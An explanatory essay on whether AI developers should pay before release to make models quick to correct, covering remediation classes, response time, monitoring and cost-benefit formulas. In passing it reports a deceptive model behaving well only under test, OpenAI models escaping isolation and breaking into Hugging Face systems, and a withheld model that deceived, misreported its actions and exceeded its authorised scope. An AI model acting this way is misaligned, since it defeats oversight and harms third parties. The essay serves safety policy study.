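# Should AI Developers Pay in Advance to Make Released Models Quick to Fix?

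## What a developer can change after a model is released

Developers of large AI models keep changing them after release. They replace one version with another, tighten the filters around a model, ban users, and sometimes take a model offline. Remediation is any such action that stops or reduces harm from a released model, and its speed depends partly on what the developer built beforehand. Should developers pay to prepare before they know whether anything will go wrong? The question arises because testing before release misses faults and some dangers appear only when users find new ways to use a model.

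*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons why testing falls short. Testing methods are new, and models have too many possible uses to test them all. Some failures occur only when a model interacts with other software, other models or a determined attacker. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Other risks arise only after testing, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as giving it tools or running it as an agent, a program that works through a task over many steps by itself. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the company's only change is to let users send more prompts per hour. Homemade agents that used to stall can then run without a break, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's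 government.

Developers also expect testing to miss some flaws. Before Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They looked above all for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a field, and found none. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still said that someone would likely find one eventually.

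### How a model reaches its users

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, so a developer's options after release depend mostly on who has a copy.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, either in a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The developer usually adds written instructions before the conversation and may also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The developer can change the weights, the instructions and the classifier on its own machines, and users do not have to install anything.

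Many customers reach the same models through a cloud company instead. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside its own platform. Developers have less control there. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a help page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS stores all traffic for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules out sharing that traffic with the developer. A developer can supply a new version or ask AWS to drop an old one, but it needs AWS to act. It also depends on AWS or a customer to notice misuse that shows only in Bedrock traffic.

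A developer can have even less control over a model once the military uses it. Axios, in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), reported on a court filing in which Anthropic said it has no visibility into its models, and no technical means of shutting them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations. If this description is right, a developer can lose access to a model even when the model's weights are not public.

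An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but cannot make them. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer cannot force them to switch to a corrected version either.

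Withdrawal means ending access to a model that the developer runs on its own or a partner's servers. Recall means getting back or disabling copies that others already hold, which is far harder. The EU's AI Act defines these terms differently. Under *Article 3*, "disabling the use" of a system already made available to deployers (the organisations that use it) is a recall, while "withdrawal" means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a hosted system for existing business customers would therefore seem to be a recall under the Act.

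Finally, customers build products on top of the model, such as a bank's help desk, a coding tool or a tutoring app. The developer can change the model but not these products, and a change to the model may break them. If a developer shortens the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, customers' prompts that exceed the new limit stop working. People also adapt to a model. When the Pentagon decided to phase out Claude, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping out the model on a classified network would take minutes and retraining staff would take much longer.

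### Five classes of correction

For models whose access the developer still controls, O'Brien and colleagues sort the available corrections into five classes, which developers can combine.

1. **Limits on users.** The developer blocks particular people, groups or places, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. OpenAI once blocked its service in the whole of Italy.
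2. **Limits on frequency.** The developer caps prompts per hour, calls to other software, or the number of users or applications. In the invented case of the runaway agents, the company brings back its old hourly limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.
3. **Limits on capabilities or features.** The developer filters outputs, shortens the context window, stops users from training the model further, or tries to remove a dangerous skill. Fable 5 has had a restriction of this type from the start: as Anthropic explained at its launch, requests on some risky topics get their answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
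4. **Limits on uses.** The developer forbids certain applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, bars Claude from autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
5. **Shutdown.** The developer pulls the model from the market, powers down the machines, or destroys the model altogether. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output.

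The third class includes both removing a capability, so that the model cannot do something, and the more common method of training the model to refuse. Refusal training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues list both methods under removal, but concede in a footnote that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the capability in place.

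Developers also use the terms "patch" and "rollback", which do not correspond exactly to the five classes. A patch changes a model, its instructions or its safeguards to fix one fault without replacing the whole system. A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one.

The framework has four stages, taken from computer security. In *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, writes a response plan and agrees on backups with customers. *Monitoring* means gathering data on the model's behaviour and use, sorting real incidents from false alarms, and escalating serious cases. *Execution* starts with containment, which stops the harm from spreading and can be as simple as closing an account. The developer then repairs the underlying fault, which may take much longer. (O'Brien and colleagues use "remediation" only for that repair; in its wider sense it also covers containment.)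 In *follow-up*, the developer decides whether the model is fit to return, tells customers and regulators, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

### Where the time goes

Time to remediate runs from the start of a problem to a working fix in use. It has five parts:

time to remediate = detecting + deciding + building + testing + rolling out

Response time is measured from when the problem begins, so a developer that repairs a fault within an hour of hearing about it, three weeks after misuse began, has taken three weeks. The parts of a response can overlap, and some responses don't need every part. A rollback needs little building because the earlier version already exists, and closing an account needs almost none.

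| Part | What the developer has to do | What it can buy before release |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notice the harm or misuse | Stored logs, automatic monitoring, channels for outside reports |
| Deciding | Judge the severity and choose a response | Written triggers, named decision-makers, enough reviewers |
| Building | Make the fix | Stored earlier versions with their settings |
| Testing | Check that the fix works and breaks nothing else | A standing set of tests, including past attacks |
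| Rolling out | Get the fix to every user | Spare computing capacity for a fallback model, user identity checks, contract terms |

**Detecting** depends on records. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging the model version, the documents the model retrieved, the instructions it sent to tools, the approvals users gave, and the output of safety detectors, as well as prompts and answers. Developers also have to keep these records for a while. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation alone will miss it. It therefore introduced 30-day storage of customer data with Fable 5, a change it admits "carries real costs for us with customers".

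Banks and other regulated firms found the storage hard to accept, and Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design an alternative. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, software scans them for signs of serious misuse, and the warnings go to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. This keeps the records but leaves some of the decisions to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so for now Anthropic lacks some of the records it calls necessary.

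**Deciding** what to do can take longer than any technical step. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers write down in advance what would trigger a response. In one of their examples, evidence that someone is using the model to design a new pathogen would trigger an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers would then keep the current model, and everyone else would go back to the previous one. They also want the plan to specify who may act. In another hypothetical case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit cuts off most users. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out what is happening, but the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep. The team leader has authority under the plan to shut the model down without them, and does so.

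Good alerts don't help if nobody has time to read them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking "time-to-review-and-patch", the time human staff take to review and fix a problem after an automatic monitor flags it. Review teams are small relative to the activity they oversee, and they cannot grow quickly during an incident. Too many false alarms add to the problem because reviewers learn to ignore alerts.

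Some companies designate who has authority, at least over release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, makes a designated officer responsible for approving decisions to deploy models. None of its eight governance commitments covers incident procedures, although the 2025 version committed Anthropic to developing them. The company may well keep such procedures in another document.

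**Building and testing** a fix is fastest when the developer can return to a good earlier version, but a saved copy of the weights may not be enough to restore it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as a procedure that developers should test beforehand. For agents, the recovery package may have to include the old configuration, the matching tool versions, the rules that route requests, and a way to restore the agent's memory. Rollback cannot undo some effects, such as changes the agent has made in other people's systems. The earlier version may also have the same fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once. A new fix needs its own tests because it can cause new problems.

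A developer can withdraw a model more easily if its users have a replacement. A fallback model is an older or weaker model that takes over when another is blocked or withdrawn, and it needs enough computing capacity to handle the extra traffic. For hospitals or power companies, the backup might be ordinary software or human operators.

Identity checks let a developer cut off some users and keep serving the rest. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality.

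A service contract that guarantees minimum uptime puts pressure on the developer to switch a dangerous model back on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, refund terms settled in advance, and a requirement that customers in critical fields maintain a backup. Contracts with partners that hold the weights also need to oblige those partners to carry out the developer's corrections.

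Rehearsals test all five parts together. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends holding regular drills and recording how long it takes to contain each simulated incident. The practice does not seem well established. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for exercises and standard playbooks.

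### Readiness and prevention

All of these purchases reduce how long a fault lasts. Prevention lowers the chance that a developer releases the fault, through work such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, testing for dangerous capabilities, and hiring people to attack the model before launch. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates the two by listing data filtering and staged access under safety mitigations, and "serious incident response readiness" under the company's internal responsibilities.

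Some spending both makes a model safer at release and makes it quicker to fix later. A safeguard classifier blocks dangerous requests from the first day, and the developer can adjust it later without retraining the main model. But safeguards also block some harmless requests, known as false positives, and Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad.

O'Brien and colleagues argue for corrections but still call prevention "the best cure", and their pathogen example shows why. If a user has already received the design and shared it, closing the account won't contain it, and repairing the model can only stop the next person from getting the same help.

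## The main views and where they part

Before a launch, a developer with a spare team of engineers could have them build tools for correcting the model later, look for more faults now, or work on the next product and deal with faults as they turn up. People who write about AI safety disagree over which is best, though few favor only one, and OpenAI has at times argued for all three.

### Prepare before release

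O'Brien and colleagues make the fullest case for preparation. They expect testing to miss some catastrophic risks, and they think a model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people have used it. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, a model that invented facts, were withdrawn within days, before other companies could build much on them. If hospitals and power companies had been running a model in their software for two years, customers and shareholders would press the developer to keep it going, and regulators might too.

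Planning early costs less, because customers who are still choosing a model can arrange a backup, while those who already depend on one may have to rebuild their product. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to do most of the work before launch, starting with keeping control over access to the model, which the rest of their plan depends on. They admit that outside researchers have good reasons to want more than superficial access, and recommend looking for ways to provide it without publishing the weights.

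They also want a permanent response team, modelled on the security operations centre, which typically watches a company's systems around the clock. At an AI company, the team would read logs, gather intelligence on attackers' methods, keep the response plan current, and have a direct line to senior management and the government. It would train for likely or severe events and learn general procedures for behaviour that nobody foresaw, such as how to judge severity, which temporary limits to impose during an investigation, and whom to call. These procedures are probably their best answer to the complaint that nobody can plan for an unknown fault, since most of the steps are the same whatever the fault is.

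O'Brien and colleagues want developers to include customers in the plan through their contracts and to warn publicly that they may restrict or withdraw a model. Because several companies' models may have the same fault, they also want developers and governments to share information about threats and set up secure channels for emergencies. They suggest that developers could pool the losses from withdrawing a model, much as shipowners pool losses through mutual insurance clubs.

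They leave open who should have the authority to pull a model, but they like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. Amazon similarly lets customer support staff pull a product after complaints about defects. They also think some responses should need no human decision. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and a team that has to meet before acting could do little about a failure that fast.

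Preparation also gives the developer more choices. A company that can only leave a model alone or shut it down for everyone will hesitate to act on weak evidence, because a shutdown breaks customers' products and drives some customers to competitors. If it can lower an hourly usage limit or restrict one feature, it can act earlier and reverse the step if the alarm was false.

O'Brien and colleagues rely on comparisons with cybersecurity, finance and nuclear power, and on invented scenarios. They do not estimate what a response team would cost or how much harm it would prevent. They say they are not aware that existing correction tools are good enough for a range of potentially catastrophic scenarios, and they leave the technical work to others. A developer could therefore follow their advice closely and still have no working fix when it needs one.

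### React and learn

Supporters of reacting argue that the same uncertainty is a reason to wait. If testers can't predict how a model will fail, the people who write its response plan probably can't either, and any money they spend preparing for the wrong failure is wasted. A developer that waits can spend the money on the fault that appears. Economists who study computer security have built formal models of this trade-off. Real use also produces information that laboratory testing can't, because users try things that testers never thought of.

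OpenAI calls its version of this *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what happens after each release to guide safety work on the next model. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, decided that putting AI into many people's hands would expose its flaws quickly and was the best way to reach a safe future. The safety researcher Jan Leike resigned that year, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that there was "no proven playbook" and that empirical understanding could help guide them, as Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reported.

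In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the view more fully. Its argument depends on AI progressing gradually. OpenAI believes each system will be only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can make the next model safe by learning from the current one, and society has time to adapt. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." If AI instead went from toys to world-changing machines in one jump, developers would get no practice on intermediate systems and could only treat today's weak models with far more caution than those models seem to deserve. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

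If the gradual picture is right, the argument is a good one, because faults show up while models are still too weak to do great damage, and the developer pays only for fixes it has seen a need for. If danger can instead arrive suddenly, the method fails when faults can do the most damage. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw big advantages in learning from deployment but worried that developers would fail to anticipate precisely the dangerous situations in which something changes suddenly. His *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* also warned against drawing too simple a lesson from GPT-2, arguing that anyone who dismisses OpenAI's decision as silly without working out why it was a mistake is in serious trouble.

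Both sides can cite events from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other model use that involved tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI now considers its original safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that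 can hack on their own. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it needs an approach that builds on the framework and goes beyond it. Supporters of reacting to problems as they arise can say that a safety plan less than three years old did not fit the problem that arose. Their opponents can reply that some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Heavier procedures also add expense and delay. OpenAI said its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring runs constantly and uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Some safety research seems to have waited too, since OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the hardened systems first. (Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.) Mowshowitz pointed out that if developers treat safety requirements as boxes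 to tick, they can satisfy all of them and get none of the benefit.

OpenAI still supports learning by doing. In its October 2026 policy proposals, it urged governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and tighten the rules later, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". OpenAI also treats broad access as part of safety. In a 2026 statement of its aims, it argues that a future where power is widely spread is safer because more people can help build society's defences.

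The company has become much more careful about its own models, though. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quoted Altman as writing that "caution is warranted" in this phase of development. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", which OpenAI repeated in a policy statement. This shift is consistent with the 2025 argument, because OpenAI already expected that some risks might one day outweigh a model's benefits. In that case, it said, it might release the model only to trusted users, or keep the model private and release the tools and technologies the model had developed.

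### Prevent or hold back

O'Brien and colleagues begin their case by conceding that good engineering puts designing out hazards before responding to accidents, a principle they cite from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A factory that cleans its machines with a flammable solvent can buy alarms and sprinklers, but if it switches to a solvent that doesn't burn, it doesn't have to rely on them. Similarly, if a model cannot design a pathogen, its developer does not need to catch the user who asks for one.

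Prevention matters most where harm is irreversible, as when a pathogen design or a model's weights have leaked. O'Brien and colleagues note that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role may be safer than relying on a fallback. Cutting the time it takes to fix a model from a week to an hour would do little in these cases.

When a developer can't remove a hazard, or can't tell whether it has, the remaining preventive step is to hold the model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

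Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has extended this principle from release back to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI aspires to make these documents a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but doubts that AI developers can easily match the rigour of those industries. In November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

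These proposals make sense if a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, because a plan for withdrawing released models doesn't help then. But prevention also has trouble with unknown faults, since a developer can design out only the hazards it knows about and hold back only models that look dangerous in its tests. Holding a model back also deprives users of its benefits with certainty, even though the harm it prevents may be uncertain.

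### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the same day it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the launch had been due in October. The decision was a rare case of a leading developer publicly giving up a nearly finished product for safety reasons. CBS News covered it alongside warnings from industry leaders about increasingly powerful AI in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

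The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported its actions. These results mattered because OpenAI planned to run both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on the model, as Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray wrote that it was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. An agent with both faults is particularly hard to correct after release, because developers rely partly on its own account of its work to discover problems.

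OpenAI had not expected GPT-6 Astra to behave worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When it launched Astra earlier the same month, OpenAI described the new model as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. Evidently, a developer cannot assume that a new version will keep the good behaviour of the previous one. An older version can therefore be a useful fallback, and OpenAI already had a recent one on the market.

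This meant that much less was lost by holding the new model back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, customers lost a model that should have been a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But they still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait for a newer Astra model was weeks rather than years, although OpenAI still bore the cost of building a model it could not sell.

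OpenAI made its larger sacrifices earlier in the process. It reported in August that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to its later account of Astra's development, it restarted a large run on 28 August under new security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI has not said what these delays cost. The same decision would be much harder for a developer that had no recent model to sell in the meantime, or had a competitor about to overtake it.

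Most of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison makes the choice look easier than it was. Engineers know what brakes must do and can measure how often they fail, but Baronchelli said that OpenAI's information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but objected that the company had judged itself. He wants independent oversight, so that such decisions do not depend on a voluntary process.

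The decision is good evidence that tests before release can catch serious faults, and that a company will sometimes act on the results. It doesn't show whether tests catch enough serious faults. OpenAI found these two faults because it had tests for them, but O'Brien and colleagues worry about faults for which nobody has written a test.

### Where the views are compatible

Barez's position shows that the views combine easily. He was glad that OpenAI had stopped the release. But he told the Science Media Centre that developers also need safeguards that let them keep control, notice when a model crosses a boundary, and intervene, because testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend something similar, and they rank prevention above correction.

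Learning from incidents also requires some preparation. A company that kept no logs can't find out how a user got past its safeguards, and one without spare staff will be slow to investigate. Lessons from one model can also help a developer prepare the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. Both views therefore support paying for good record-keeping before release. They disagree over more specific spending, such as on a filter for a type of misuse that nobody has yet attempted.

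In practice, large developers put some money into each kind of safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers isolated research environments, testing and close monitoring for internal use, and misuse protection and incident response after release. The company had already defended layering safeguards this way in 2025, arguing that every layer would then have to fail for an accident to happen.

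The layers still compete for staff, computing power and time, and they can weaken each other. O'Brien and colleagues fear that competition will tempt developers to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on corrections afterwards. If that happens, money spent on readiness could make incidents more common. Holding a model back, in turn, prevents its developer from learning from public use. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield doubts that the choice of pace matters so much. Slowing down "isn't the point", he told the Science Media Centre; he wants governments to set enforceable limits.

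### The questions that divide them

**How fast does harm build up?** If a model gives slightly bad advice for a month, its developer can wait for complaints and then fix it. In O'Brien and colleagues' example of the runaway agents, the harm grew slowly enough for journalists to discover it first. When a model fails quickly, there is no time to wait for someone to notice, and some harms take only a single answer.

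OpenAI's rules for its own research give an idea of how much time even a well-prepared company needs. Under the August 2026 procedures, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they should pause the activity. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, and that its systems automatically stop a training job if they detect that a model has reached the internet. Unless such an automatic stop applies, nearly all of the possible delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. A fault like Knight Capital's would have done all its damage within an hour.

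**Do prepared fixes work?** Preparation helps little if the fix fails. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers use one company's leaked model to develop ways past another company's filters. The second company has prepared well, with monitoring and automatic bans, but it cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough. It considers limiting the model to approved customers but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts. It then takes the model offline for everyone, which is the only one of its prepared measures that stops the harm.

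Repairs to the model itself may be no more reliable. Barez warned, in comments to the Science Media Centre, that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix it, and he asked for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. If such fixes usually hold, a prepared developer can keep its model running through most incidents. If they usually fail, the developer should spend less on fast patches and more on preventing problems and helping customers cope when a model is withdrawn.

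**Does one preparation serve many incidents?** The case for reacting instead of preparing is strongest when the preparation is narrow. A filter for one kind of attack is wasted if attackers choose another, and OpenAI outgrew its safety framework, which suggests that written rules can become outdated quickly. But logs, trained staff and the ability to cut off a user are useful in almost any incident. Monitoring that takes 20% extra computing power may also be reasonable despite its high cost, because developers don't need to predict the next fault for it to be useful. The plan by O'Brien and colleagues includes both types of preparation, and a reader could accept its response team but doubt its list of specific triggers.

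**Does the developer still control the weights?** A developer that doesn't has to rely mostly on what it did beforehand, although someone else may still be able to act. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large deployments run on cloud companies' machines, so those companies could help identify harmful copies and switch them off, though not copies on private hardware. Supporters of open release accept that they can't recall a model and think the benefits are worth it. Their opponents here are usually people who favour prevention, because preparing to correct a model makes sense only for someone who can correct it.

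**Who bears the harm?** When other people suffer the consequences of waiting, a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to prepare less than the public would want. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and a victim of misuse may never have heard of the model involved.

Caution can also harm people, often different people from those it protects. A safeguard that blocks too much hinders a biologist with a harmless question, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. Even the choice of correction therefore affects who is harmed. Shutting a model down protects potential victims but disrupts the customers who use it, while keeping it running during a long investigation spares those customers but leaves potential victims at risk.

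## When paying in advance costs less than reacting

Most of these disagreements are about quantities, such as how fast harm builds up and how often a prepared fix works. A simple formula combines them. Preparing pays when

n × h × (T0 − T1) × p > C

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Incidents per year | 4 |
| h | Harm per day of an incident, to everyone | $2 million |
| T0 | Days from the start of the problem to a working fix, without preparation | 10 |
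| T1 | The same, with preparation | 1 |
| p | Chance that the prepared fix works | 0.7 |
| C | Yearly cost of preparing | $30 million |

The left side is the harm that preparation avoids in a year. The figures in the last column are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real company. The yearly cost is $60 million of tools spread over the three years they last, plus $10 million a year for upkeep.

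Without preparation, this developer's incidents do $80 million of harm a year. Preparation saves nine days per incident when the fix works. It therefore avoids 4 × $2 million × 9 × 0.7 = $50.4 million of that harm, which is $20.4 million more than preparation costs.

Some of the inputs could be fairly far off without changing the result. Preparing still costs less than reacting if the fix works only 42% of the time, or if there are only two and a half incidents a year. The result is more sensitive to how long the tools last. They have to last about 18 months; if they are obsolete after one year, the yearly cost is $70 million and the developer should not buy them. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by only about two months, so tools that fit only one model version could easily become obsolete too soon.

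The formula also assumes that a failed fix wastes no time. If the developer spends a day on the prepared fix, sees it fail and then starts the ten days of ordinary work, the yearly saving drops to $48 million, which makes little difference. A fix that only seems to work is worse, because the harm continues while people believe it has stopped.

The value of p is probably the hardest to know. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical study of how much a defender must invest in finding faults, calls for developers to track over the long term whether repairs work on more than the original fault and how often later updates bring old failures back. Until developers publish such records, anyone who uses the formula has to guess p from scattered incidents and published attacks on patched safeguards.

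### The developer's share of the harm

So far h has covered harm to everyone. Suppose the developer bears only 30% of it, through lost customers, refunds and lawsuits. It then gains $15.1 million a year from preparing, about half of what it would spend. A developer that considers only its own finances will not pay, although society would be $20.4 million better off if it did.

Preparing would make sense for the developer only if it bore about 60% of the harm. Laws and contracts can raise its share. Cheaper preparation would help too, since at $15 million a year the developer would have just enough reason to pay voluntarily. More dangerous models would also give it reason to prepare. In this example, preparation is worth its cost to society once an incident does $1.2 million of harm a day, but it is worth it to the developer only at about $4 million a day.

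Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find a similar gap in the decision whether to adopt a technology. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology inefficiently. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

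### Four changes to the example

**Harm in the first hour.** Suppose an incident still does $20 million of harm over ten days, but $18 million of it comes in the first hour. The remaining harm amounts to $200,000 a day, so preparation that delivers a fix within a day saves only $5 million a year. The same $30 million would be better spent on automatic stops that act within minutes, or on prevention. Preventing two of the four incidents would save $40 million.

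**Slow detection.** Suppose seven of the ten days pass before anyone notices the problem. Even an instant fix would save just three days per incident, or $16.8 million a year, and the developer would lose money on it. Spending the $30 million on monitoring instead, with the same 70% chance of cutting detection from seven days to one, would save $33.6 million a year. Under the formula, the developer saves most by shortening whichever part of the response takes longest, which may not be the part that engineers find most interesting.

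**Rare but very large incidents.** One incident every 20 years that does $160 million of harm a day gives the same average as before, so preparing still saves $50.4 million a year. But the tools last only three years, and the chance of no incident in that time is about 86%. The developer would most likely spend $90 million and have no avoided harm to show its shareholders. It would also be very unsure of the incident rate, n. If the true rate is one incident in 50 years, preparing saves only $20.2 million a year, and a developer can't tell from a few quiet years which rate is right.

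A yearly average can also hide clusters of incidents. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops the usual assumption that attacks arrive independently. For an AI developer, four incidents in one week would be much harder to handle than four spread over a year, because the same few people would have to deal with all of them at once.

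**False alarms.** A developer that can withdraw a model quickly can also withdraw a good one by mistake. If f is the number of false alarms a year and g the cost of each, preparing pays only when

n × h × (T0 − T1) × p − f × g > C

If each false alarm takes the model offline for a day and costs its users $5 million, preparation is barely worthwhile with four false alarms a year and a net loss with five. With a milder response, such as a lower usage limit that costs users $1 million a day, preparation would still be worthwhile with 20 false alarms a year. This is a good argument for O'Brien and colleagues' advice to prepare partial restrictions as well as a shutdown.

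### How much to spend

The formula tests a single package at a fixed price, but a developer also has to decide how large the package should be. In computer security, the best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability t and costs the firm λ if it succeeds, and they write L for t × λ. Without further security, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v), so the firm's net gain is

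[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Each dollar buys less protection than the one before it, and the firm should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly a dollar. How soon that happens depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb analyze two families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. They prove that for both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. The best amount is often well below that. In one of their cases, it is $100,000 for an expected loss of $400,000.

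Gordon and Loeb model spending that makes a successful attack less likely, while spending on readiness makes an incident shorter. The algebra depends only on the expected loss, so their result should carry over to readiness if money spent on it has similarly diminishing returns. The invented developer expects $80 million of harm a year, so its spending ceiling is $29.4 million. It spends slightly more than that and still saves much more than it spends.

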